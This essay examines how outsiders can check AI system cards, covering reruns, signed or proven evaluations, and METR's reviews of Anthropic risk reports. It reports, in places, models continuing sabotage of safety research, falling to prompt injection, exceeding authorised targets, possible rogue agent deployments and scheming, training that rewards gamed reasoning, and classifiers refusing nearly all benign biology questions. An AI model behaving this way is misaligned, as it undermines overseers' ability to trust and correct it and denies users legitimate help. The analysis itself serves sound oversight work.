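A card can contain all the right results and still mislead someone who reads only its summary. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Its summary of the findings, *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, identifies three areas where the new model did worse than older ones: sabotage of safety research, prompt injection and self-harm. The summary accepts that Anthropic disclosed these results, but says the company did so quietly "beneath a reassuring headline".

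Simula writes that, in the UK institute's tests, Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older models to compromise safety research. The figures in the card are 14% for Mythos 5, 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% each for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. In this test, the institute wrote the start of the transcript so that the model appeared to have already begun sabotaging the research, then measured how often it carried on. The institute saw no sabotage when the model started from scratch. Simula's summary doesn't mention that the institute wrote the start of the transcript, which makes the result sound much worse than it is.

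The institute still called the increase noteworthy, because a model in real use might start misbehaving and then fail to stop. Its statement in the card omits the number of runs. If each model had 100 runs, the true ratio between Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview could be from about 1.6 to 30.

Anthropic printed the UK institute's findings at length, about 130 pages into the card. The card's list of key findings notes that the model more readily continues misconduct that someone else has written for it, but adds that this is not "fully novel or actively dangerous". The executive summary omits this finding and describes the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 and slightly behind Mythos Preview. In its launch announcement, Anthropic called the level of misaligned behaviour low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. These statements fairly describe Anthropic's broad audit, but a reader of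 the summary would not expect a result like the institute's.

**Prompt injection.** Here the results depend on the test. The table gives the rate of successful attacks in the card, with extended reasoning on.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, up to 100 attempts | 4.8% | 6.1% | 9.6% |
| Coding, no added safeguards | 0.45% | 0.0% | 7.03% |
| Computer use, no added safeguards | 0.82% | 0.43% | 7.14% |
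| Browser, no added safeguards | 29.7% | 5.9% | 31.5% |
| Browser, with the safeguards then in use | 6.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |

The executive summary highlights the first row, where Mythos 5 did best. Anthropic also calls Fable 5, which runs on the same model, its "most robust generally-available model" against these attacks. Compared with Opus 4.8, that is true in the first three rows. But in a browser with the safeguards then in use, attacks succeeded 13 times as often against Mythos 5 as against Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports this plainly further on and planned to introduce the updated safeguards that reduced the rate to 0%. Simula's criticism of the framing is strongest here, because the general claim conflicts with Anthropic's figures for one important use.

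Simula's complaint is weakest on self-harm, since the executive summary reports "some regressions". In long conversations without a system prompt, Mythos 5 responded appropriately 54% of the time, compared with 70% for Mythos Preview. Both figures have margins of error of about 14 points, so chance could explain the difference, but Anthropic's experts also thought Mythos 5 was slightly worse. Fable 5 reached 96% with the system prompt used on Anthropic's chat site.

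Anthropic's statement that the system prompt "largely dealt with" the problems is a little generous. Anthropic later admits that the prompt had less effect on one of the more worrying behaviors, agreeing with users that self-harm is an effective way to cope.

Simula also objects to a safeguard that made the model worse at some advanced tasks without telling users. The objection fits the 9 June version, but in the 11 June card Anthropic describes a replacement that sends such requests to an Opus model and notifies the user in the app.

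Simula says the same problems affect the whole industry. It found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5, though its summary gives no examples. It rates Anthropic above OpenAI and Google for comparing its models with competitors' and for disclosing contamination. The older o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cards also made models look less dangerous than they were, through an easy test format and a missing human baseline. Those gaps are harder to spot than Anthropic's because readers need figures from outside the card to notice them.

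Developers can put bad news first, as OpenAI did in its card for GPT-6 Astra. When a developer calls a new model "comparable" to older ones in a summary, a checker should look up which older models it means, find the worst result in the relevant section, and see whether a reader of the summary would have expected that result.

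## Reproducing a card's results from outside

A reader who doubts a number in a card can try to reproduce it by rerunning the test. If the results agree, the developer probably measured what it said it measured. If they differ, the reason is often more informative than either number. Outsiders testing frontier models nearly always lack something the developer had.

### What a rerun needs

The table lists six requirements and how far an ordinary customer could meet them for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

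| Requirement | Why it matters | What a customer could get |
|---|---|---|
| The same model version | Another version may behave differently | Fable 5, but not Mythos 5 or the helpful-only version |
| The test items | Other questions may be easier or harder | Public benchmarks, but not the unpublished biology tasks |
| The grading code | Two graders can score one answer differently | Only where the test's makers have published it |
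| The prompts and tools | They change what the model can do | Some, but not Anthropic's internal set-ups |
| The computing budget | More attempts or longer reasoning can raise a score | Whatever the customer can pay for |
| The safeguards in the same state | A blocked question can count as a wrong answer | The model with its safeguards on |

Simula found that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in Anthropic's card because they depend on internal testing frameworks, proprietary methods, large computing budgets or configurations that the public API doesn't offer. Simula adds that such practices are common across the industry.

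Public coding and mathematics benchmarks are the easiest to rerun. Tests of whether a model can help with weapons are much harder, because developers often keep the questions secret and test the model with its safeguards off. Outsiders therefore usually can't repeat the tests that matter most for safety.

The model also has to be available. When Simula published its findings, Anthropic had shut down both models worldwide to comply with a US export control order, so no customer could rerun anything.

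Even a small error in a card can mislead someone trying to reproduce its results. Anthropic first wrote that Fable 5 did best at "max" effort on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, and corrected this to "high" two days later. Anyone who had rerun the test at "max" might have got a lower score and wrongly suspected Anthropic of exaggerating.

### What happened when outsiders tested Fable 5

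When Fable 5's classifiers flag a question sent through the API, the tester gets a refusal. The tester can count it as a failure or let the older Opus 4.8 answer instead. Vals AI, an independent testing company, scored the model both ways, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% (2nd place) when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions and 55.56% (94th place) when refusals counted as failures. On Vals AI's overall index, the two methods gave scores only 0.22 points apart.

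The higher score describes what a customer gets with the fallback on, and the lower one what Fable 5 answers correctly by itself. Neither measures how much science the underlying model knows, which is what matters for a claim about dangerous ability. Anthropic can also adjust the classifiers at any time, so a rerun could give a different score even if the model hasn't changed.

Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. This is itself a safety result, because it gives outside confirmation that the classifiers react strongly to these subjects. Outside testing has not shown that the classifiers would stop someone trying to get past them.

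Outside testers also have test material they want to keep private. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of reasoning tests, at first declined to test Fable 5 on its private questions because Anthropic would have kept them for 30 days.

Comparisons between two models raise the same problem about safeguards. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a very hard or unsolvable task and checks whether it oversteps the limits it was given. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol "without production safeguards" went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. That sentence doesn't make clear whether Astra's safeguards were on. If they were, they may account for some of the improvement. To repeat the comparison, an outsider would need the tasks and a copy of GPT-5.6 Sol with its safeguards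 removed.

### A score belongs to a model and its setup

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions, scored by how few actions a player needs compared with people. According to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November 2026 with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. ARC Prize's own table, *Results*, lists 100.00% and doesn't name the setup.

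The difference lies in the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. With the standard harness, only the model's notes carry over from one request to the next. The adapted harness also carries over the model's private reasoning, and when the conversation gets too long, it summarises the earlier part, which OpenAI calls compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the previous model's scores and costs with both harnesses.

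| Reasoning level | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7%, about $26,000 | 98.6%, about $17,000 |
| High | 54.8%, about $41,000 | 99.9%, about $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5%, about $38,000 | 98.0%, about $21,000 |
| None | 35.2%, about $50,000 | 96.7%, about $23,000 |

OpenAI advertised the 99.9%, but someone who reran the test at the low level with the standard harness would get 17.5%. Both numbers are genuine, though the person rerunning the test might conclude that OpenAI had made its number up. ARC Prize explains that the standard harness is for comparing models under the same minimal conditions, while the adapted one shows how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it.

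Mixing scores from the two harnesses exaggerates progress. ARC Prize's table lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6, but only the GPT-5.6 score comes from the standard harness. When both models use that harness, the score rises from about 8% to 63%, which is still a very large increase.

The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* makes the opposite mistake, overstating the harness's role. In July, OpenAI had raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% by enabling retained reasoning and compaction, as it describes in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The better harness helped a lot, but the older model still scored far below 99.9%.

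A low score from an outsider's generic harness is weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. To check a claim about how a product behaves, outsiders should rerun the evaluation with the product's own settings.

### Two reruns that changed how people read a number

In December 2024, OpenAI claimed that its o3 model had solved 25% of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. Epoch AI, the research institute that created the test, published its own result of around 10% on 18 April 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*).

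Epoch, quoted in BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, suggested that the scores may differ because OpenAI used a more powerful internal setup, more computing, or a different set of problems (180 instead of Epoch's 290). Chance is an unlikely explanation, since with samples of those sizes, a gap of 15 percentage points has a 95% interval of roughly 8 to 22 points.

The difference in problems can't easily explain the whole gap either. Epoch's 10% is about 29 correct answers out of 290. If those 290 problems included the original 180, and all 29 correct answers came from that set, o3 would still have scored only 16% on it. More computing power or a better setup probably explains much of the rest.

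OpenAI hadn't necessarily said anything false, because its December results also included a lower score that matched Epoch's. But the 25% now looked like the most OpenAI could get out of o3 rather than what a customer should expect. OpenAI now reports 98% for GPT-6 Astra on the test's hardest tier, so the o3 scores no longer show what its models can do.

Epoch could do the retest because, unlike most outsiders, it had the questions. OpenAI had access too. It had commissioned and owned 300 of the questions, and could see the statements and solutions for all but 50, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Epoch could compare a model's score on those 50 with its score on the rest, and a much lower score on the 50 would suggest that access had helped. But a score of 25% on 50 questions has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the comparison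 would not detect a modest advantage.

In a more recent case, GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of the weights in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open-weight model, and the model's score on a public mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Before the change, the model had repeated itself until it ran out of space on 93% of the problems. An independent tester then ran the unedited model with its long reasoning mode off, which is the default, and got 44% to 52%, according to Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026). The edit had mostly fixed a fault that users could avoid by changing one setting. On a Google model that rarely repeats itself, similar edits raised the score from 6.8% to 7.7% at most.

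This case shows how easily outsiders can check a result when the weights and the test are both public, although it involved neither a card nor a safety claim. The tester's main contribution was a comparison that the original result lacked.

### Results signed by hardware

Two kinds of proposal aim to let people trust a result without repeating the test. The cheaper kind relies on a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a sealed area of a computer that other software cannot read or interfere with. The chip holds a secret key that it uses to sign statements about what ran inside. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, use this to produce signed entries for model cards:

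1. The developer loads the model, the test data and a measuring script into the enclave.
2. The enclave computes a hash of the model and of the data. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.
3. The script runs the test and calculates the score.
4. The enclave signs a statement that ties the score to both hashes and to the exact script.
5. A reader's software checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate, and checks that the script is one that somebody the reader trusts has approved for this measurement.

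A valid signature shows that this script, run on this model and this data, gave this score. The developer can't change the score afterwards or swap in a better model. But the reader has to trust the chip maker, and anyone who extracted a chip's signing key could forge results.

Signing added at most 0.35% to the time an accuracy test took. That figure excludes any time added by running the test in an enclave. The largest model Duddu and colleagues tried had 14.7 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which is tiny by current standards.

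*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which an auditor and a developer each send encrypted files to a secure enclave, so the auditor never sees the weights and the developer never sees the questions. This could solve the problem ARC Prize had with Fable 5. The enclave publishes the signed score in a public log and can later confirm to users that an answer came from the audited model. The largest model tested was a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

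Schnabl and colleagues used an enclave without a GPU, the kind of chip that normally runs such models. Producing 100,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary GPU. At the speeds they measured, it would take about 15 hours instead of eight minutes. They give the extra cost over a GPU as 21.7 times, but by their own prices that is the figure for ordinary processors without an enclave. The enclave roughly doubles it, to about 48 times. They expect suitable GPUs to reduce the extra cost to perhaps five times.

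Schnabl and colleagues also had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave. The compressed version scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, while the full version scored 58.9% on a GPU. The signature on the lower score would be valid, but the score might describe a model that nobody uses. Frontier models run on many GPUs at once, which the enclaves Schnabl and colleagues considered did not support.

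### Results with a mathematical proof

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a calculation gave a certain result while keeping part of the input secret, here the model's weights. It doesn't depend on trusting a chip maker. The method in South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, works like this:

1. The developer converts the model into a long list of arithmetic conditions. This gives a large key for making proofs and a small one for checking them.
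2. The developer runs the test in the usual way and records each input and output.
3. For each output, the developer makes a proof that it follows from the input and from weights with a particular hash.
4. The developer publishes the proofs together, or combines them into one proof of the overall score that hides the individual answers.
5. Later, a user can pick any answer the product gave and challenge the developer to prove that it came from weights with the same hash.

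The first four steps prove that a model with this score exists. Only the fifth checks whether customers are getting that model, and each challenge covers a single answer. Random challenges can still deter cheating. If a developer secretly used a cheaper model for 5% of its answers, 60 random challenges would have about a 95% chance of detecting it.

For a small language model with 250,000 parameters, checking a proof, which is the reader's part, took under three seconds, but making it took 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes) and needed a 219-gigabyte key. A language model needs a new proof for every token it writes.

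Proving time and key size grow roughly in line with the number of operations. If they also grew in line with parameters, an 8-billion-parameter model would need almost three years per token and a key of about seven million gigabytes. This is a crude estimate for a system that accepts any kind of model, and proof systems built for language models can be much faster. South and colleagues say that these limits currently rule out frontier models.

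### Choosing the test and the run

A signature or proof guarantees only the arithmetic, so outsiders can still question the developer's choices before and after the calculation. A signed score on the bias test BBQ would not add support for the claim that "GPT-5 is fair". A signed score of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 on ARC-AGI-3 would have been authentic, but OpenAI tripled the model's score on the public games by changing two settings.

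A developer could also run a test many times and publish only the best result. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of getting each of 100 questions right. In 20 independent runs, its best score will be about 87% on average, and the signature on that run will still be genuine. To rule this out, the developer would have to commit to the test and the number of runs beforehand, or record every run in a public log.

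Developers could start with the classifiers that screen requests as a safeguard. These are probably much smaller than the models they protect, so they should take far less compute to run in an enclave. An outside body could supply a secret set of dangerous and harmless requests, and the developer could publish signed figures for the share of dangerous requests the classifier missed and the share of harmless ones it blocked. Both the requests and the classifier would stay private.

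## Having outsiders review unpublished evidence

A developer that cannot publish its evidence can still show it to outside experts. They read the unredacted report and internal data, question the staff and publish a verdict. The public learns whether the experts found the case convincing, but sees only part of the evidence.

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports in this way. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received both redacted and unredacted drafts from Anthropic, so it could judge whether the redactions mattered to the argument.

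Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training. It therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them publish reasoned conclusions. In October, it announced that a METR team now had "employee-like access".

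### What the terms allow

The value of an outside reviewer's verdict depends largely on the terms the reviewer and developer agree to. Access and time limit what reviewers can find, and the developer's rights over the text limit what they can publish.

Before Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) assessed how well the model could do AI research. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also gave METR ten business days of API access, which METR used to run a few tests of its own. METR drafted a summary for the system card, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR signed off on the final text. METR discloses this at the top of the summary on its website. When a card includes an evaluator's statement, a checker should look for the evaluator's own page, because the developer may have influenced the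 wording.

A veto gives a developer more control, since the developer can block an unwelcome review entirely. Anthropic had a veto over the October review of the section on misaligned models in its August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose the veto and write that Anthropic redacted nothing and that its feedback changed none of their conclusions. They worked only from the internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Their disclosure is reassuring about this review, but readers never see vetoed reviews, so the published ones may be more favorable than average.

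A right to redact is narrower, because the developer can remove confidential information but not the reviewers' conclusion. Reviewers also need to be free to say that the developer removed something and whether it mattered, because otherwise readers can't tell a redacted review from a complete one.

METR took no payment for its longest assessment of Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), although Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly for analysing data. Donations fund METR, so it would not lose a fee over a harsh finding, but Anthropic could still deny it access next time.

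### The survey behind a "very low" risk

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Its main reason was that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace the company's own entry-level researchers. Most of the automated tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

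Survey participants judged whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." But it disclosed in the Opus 4.6 system card that five of the 16 had at first chosen something other than the lowest answer. Anthropic had then contacted those five and concluded that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection.

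METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* reports that one of the five never directly answered the question and that Anthropic counted the missing answer as a no. Readers of the card could not have known this, but Anthropic disclosed it in correspondence with METR. METR proposed a more accurate summary: fifteen people thought the chance was below 50% after follow-up, and one did not answer.

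METR had larger objections to the survey itself. The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, they would all have ticked that box, and Anthropic could have reported a unanimous result. Anthropic also told employees in the survey that it was one of the main inputs for ruling a higher danger level in or out, and asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think Anthropic put strong pressure on them, but saw only summaries of those conversations.

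The reasoning also had a gap, because ruling out full automation does not rule out the danger. Progress might speed up enormously if AI carried out all the experiments, even with people still choosing the direction of research.

METR called the report's evidence "inadequate" and said that, on that evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion that the risk was very low. It agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. Some of this evidence appeared only after the model's release. Anthropic was probably right in February, but it had not yet given readers good enough reason to believe its conclusion.

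METR published two versions of the review. The updated one leaves out the complaint about the missing answer because METR assumed Anthropic would correct its report. METR recommends the original, which is the better record of what Anthropic first told the public. METR shared the finished versions with Anthropic on 27 April. Neither version covers the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had already built.

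### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

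The public sentence matched the central estimate but did not say how close that estimate was to two. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Anthropic did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", which is hard to dispute because the indicator stood at 1.97.

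The factor of two matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses it as a threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the version in force since July. Anthropic crosses the threshold when it observes its models improving, or expects them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause.

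METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), dated 5 November, agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but says it is plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early warning should come before the danger. However, the public version of the August report gave readers little reason to suspect that the threshold might have been crossed, and they learned of this possibility 16 weeks after 15 July.

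METR's two reviews of the August report covered misaligned models and automated research. Neither covered the section on chemical and biological weapons, where Anthropic disclosed the lapse that The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

### What METR could not show its readers

Alongside the November review, METR published a broader study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

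Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Anthropic's August sentence was about a slightly different quantity, the speed-up due to AI. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Four-fifths of a doubling would be a factor of about 1.8, so by that estimate Anthropic's "not yet" could still have been true in October.

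Readers can check very little of this. METR writes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the missing material includes the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers would need that analysis to judge whether the acceleration is likely to continue.

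From the public evidence alone, someone could reasonably believe that Anthropic had sped up a great deal or hardly at all. The main part of that evidence is Anthropic's general capability index, which METR estimates has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that METR thought most of them fitted about equally well. Including other developers' models gives 1.4.

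METR's confidence in "about twice" therefore rests partly on evidence that readers cannot examine. According to METR, much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert with the same access might have reached a different figure. METR admitted that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

According to METR, Anthropic said it made the redactions because the material was confidential and might help rival developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that they protected commercially sensitive details.

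This is a serious reason, because publishing a method for faster AI research could worsen the danger METR was assessing. It is also convenient for Anthropic, which chose what to redact and would lose most if rivals caught up. METR reported the reason without endorsing it. A second reviewer could read the same material without any of it reaching a competitor, and Mowshowitz suggests that Congress ask for the full report.

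### Companies that could leave without notice

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored them.

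METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. It wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each company on which confidential information it could use, and then wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public version, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements.

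But any company could withdraw without notice until it had approved the use of its confidential information. If one had left after reading a damning private report, the public would not know it had taken part. The report is therefore good evidence about the four companies that stayed, but weaker evidence about the industry.

METR discloses other compromises. It mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and the companies removed some interesting supporting details without the text noting it. It avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither "solidly defensible" nor especially relevant. METR says its need for good working relationships with the companies influenced such decisions. Leaving out weak claims is normal editing, but readers can't tell how often a reviewer less dependent on those relationships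 would have kept them.

### A review with little help from the company

Reviewers can also work almost entirely from published material. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In it, DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues spent about four person-months examining the safety case and described their review in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). DeepMind clarified its main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft, but otherwise had little contact with the reviewers.

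DeepMind's argument had two steps:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need to be as good at acting unnoticed as the best humans, and would also need situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and where it is running.
2. Tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

Barrett and colleagues disputed the first step by citing two accidents. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes because of an erroneous software release. In each case one bad change got through ordinary controls without anyone needing exceptional stealth, and a model with similar access might be able to make such a change on purpose.

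The CrowdStrike example is stronger than the Knight Capital one. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers wrote their own definition, with a financial threshold of $1 billion, and Knight Capital's loss falls well short of that. Still, one good counterexample shows that DeepMind needed a better argument for its first step. DeepMind had also claimed that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm, and described its support for this as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of intuition.

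The reviewers also lacked facts that DeepMind could have supplied. They could not tell whether the safety case covered only the model or also its tools and safeguards. "Internal deployment" might have meant deployment to a few research teams or to all of Google's employees, about 185,000 people. The reviewers also did not know whether anyone at DeepMind had used the safety case when deciding to release the model.

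Anyone can check these criticisms against DeepMind's paper, which is an advantage over METR's November assessment. But Barrett and colleagues could find only faults that showed in the text. They would have missed a miscounted survey answer like the one in Anthropic's report, which METR learned about only because Anthropic disclosed it in their correspondence.

### Four levels of assurance

Readers need a way to tell a light review from a thorough one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). It defines an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's claims and practices, using deep and secure access to non-public information.

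| Level | What the auditors do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examine a particular system for a limited time, relying heavily on what the company tells them | The best current practice, and the proposed starting point for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and look at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
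| AAL-3 | Take still less on trust, across the company's relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Verify continuously, and can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's reviews of the February report and the August section on misaligned models fit AAL-1 at best, because METR worked mostly from documents Anthropic wrote or summarised. The Frontier Risk Report comes closer to AAL-2, since METR looked at whole companies and ran its own tests on their internal models. The November assessment also has some features of AAL-2, including internal data and interviews, but it dealt with a single question and Anthropic could refuse requests. The DeepMind review falls outside the scale because the reviewers had only public evidence.

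None of these reviews could have ruled out deliberate deception. If a company had given METR false benchmark scores, METR might have noticed an inconsistency, but it could not have counted on doing so. A regulator that can demand records, such as the EU's AI Office, is better placed to detect such deception.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between audit work and industry jobs. Standard contracts would stop developers from shopping around for a friendly auditor. Each audit should, in their view, list the assumptions its conclusions depend on, and the conclusions should lapse when those assumptions fail. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR, so they have an interest in the demand for audits. The levels are still useful, because a reader can ask any reviewer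 which level it claims to have met.

### Whether the public has only changed whom it trusts

A sceptic could say that outside review only changes whose judgment people have to trust, from Anthropic's to METR's, because they still can't see the evidence themselves.

Outside review is still useful. METR does not sell the models, and it has publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the strength of Anthropic's evidence and about whether the company may have crossed a threshold. A second reader is also likely to catch some mistakes that the developer missed. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer overlooks 30% of serious flaws and an independent reviewer also overlooks 30%. Together they would miss only 9%. But if the reviewer works from the developer's own tables, and the flaw lies in how the developer produced them, both will probably miss it. The benefit of a second reader therefore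 depends on how much evidence the reviewers gather themselves.

The sceptic has a stronger case about evaluators' judgment. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, makes much the same point in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She accepts that outsiders will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but argues that they should not also have to trust evaluators' answers to hard scientific questions. She therefore wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible. Outsiders could then tell which evaluators are competent, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring overly friendly ones.

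Cotra also doubts that companies' claims about losing control of AI are precise enough for anyone to verify. She would rather have evaluators investigate the main questions themselves and publish what they find. Her example is METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, which explained its methods but left out its prompts and code. She tells anyone who reads it carefully that "your interpretation of what it means is about as good as mine".

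METR's review of the February report comes fairly close to that standard. A reader can see that the survey's lowest answer covers everything up to 50% and agree with METR without having to trust it. The November estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled does not meet the standard. The public evidence is consistent with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling, so readers who accept "about twice" are mostly trusting METR.

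## Following a card after publication

Reruns and outside reviews test a card's claims as of one date, but developers keep changing their products. After release, a developer may retrain a classifier, exempt more customers from it, or find that a safeguard never worked as described. Anyone who relies on a card for more than a few weeks has to check whether its claims are still accurate.

### How a true claim goes out of date

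Safeguards can change soon after release. At launch, Fable 5's classifiers blocked nearly every biology question that Vals AI sent. Anthropic has since retrained the biology classifier, which now triggers on far fewer benign requests. Vals AI's result therefore describes a version of the classifier that Anthropic no longer uses.

Developers also drop safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which introduced the stricter protections first applied to Claude Opus 4, described offline monitoring as "an important backstop". This monitoring uses slower but more accurate classifiers to check past conversations. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that it had "de-emphasized" offline monitoring because it had not proved useful enough. Anyone still relying on the 2025 document would have counted on a safeguard that was largely gone.

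How people use a model can change even if the model and its safeguards stay the same. Anthropic expects to exempt more customers from its biology classifiers over time, which would give attackers more exempt accounts to steal.

A claim may also turn out to have been wrong from the start. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that the software scoring its models during training had sometimes received their private reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) quotes the company's estimates that this happened in 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A model scored this way can learn to write reasoning that earns higher scores, which makes the reasoning worse evidence of what the model is doing and weakens any result in a card that depends on reading it. Anthropic had earlier believed it had removed almost all such leaks, so the August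 figures may also be too low.

### Reading a changelog

Anthropic published the Mythos Preview card on 7 April 2026 and corrected it the next day. The changelog lists four changes, including corrections to typos in model names and to a label that confused an internal capability index with a public one. Anthropic also removed a quotation attributed to Mythos Preview that had come from Claude Opus 4.6. The quotation was in a section of anecdotes, so no safety claim depended on it, but the mistake shows that someone had mixed up the output of two models.

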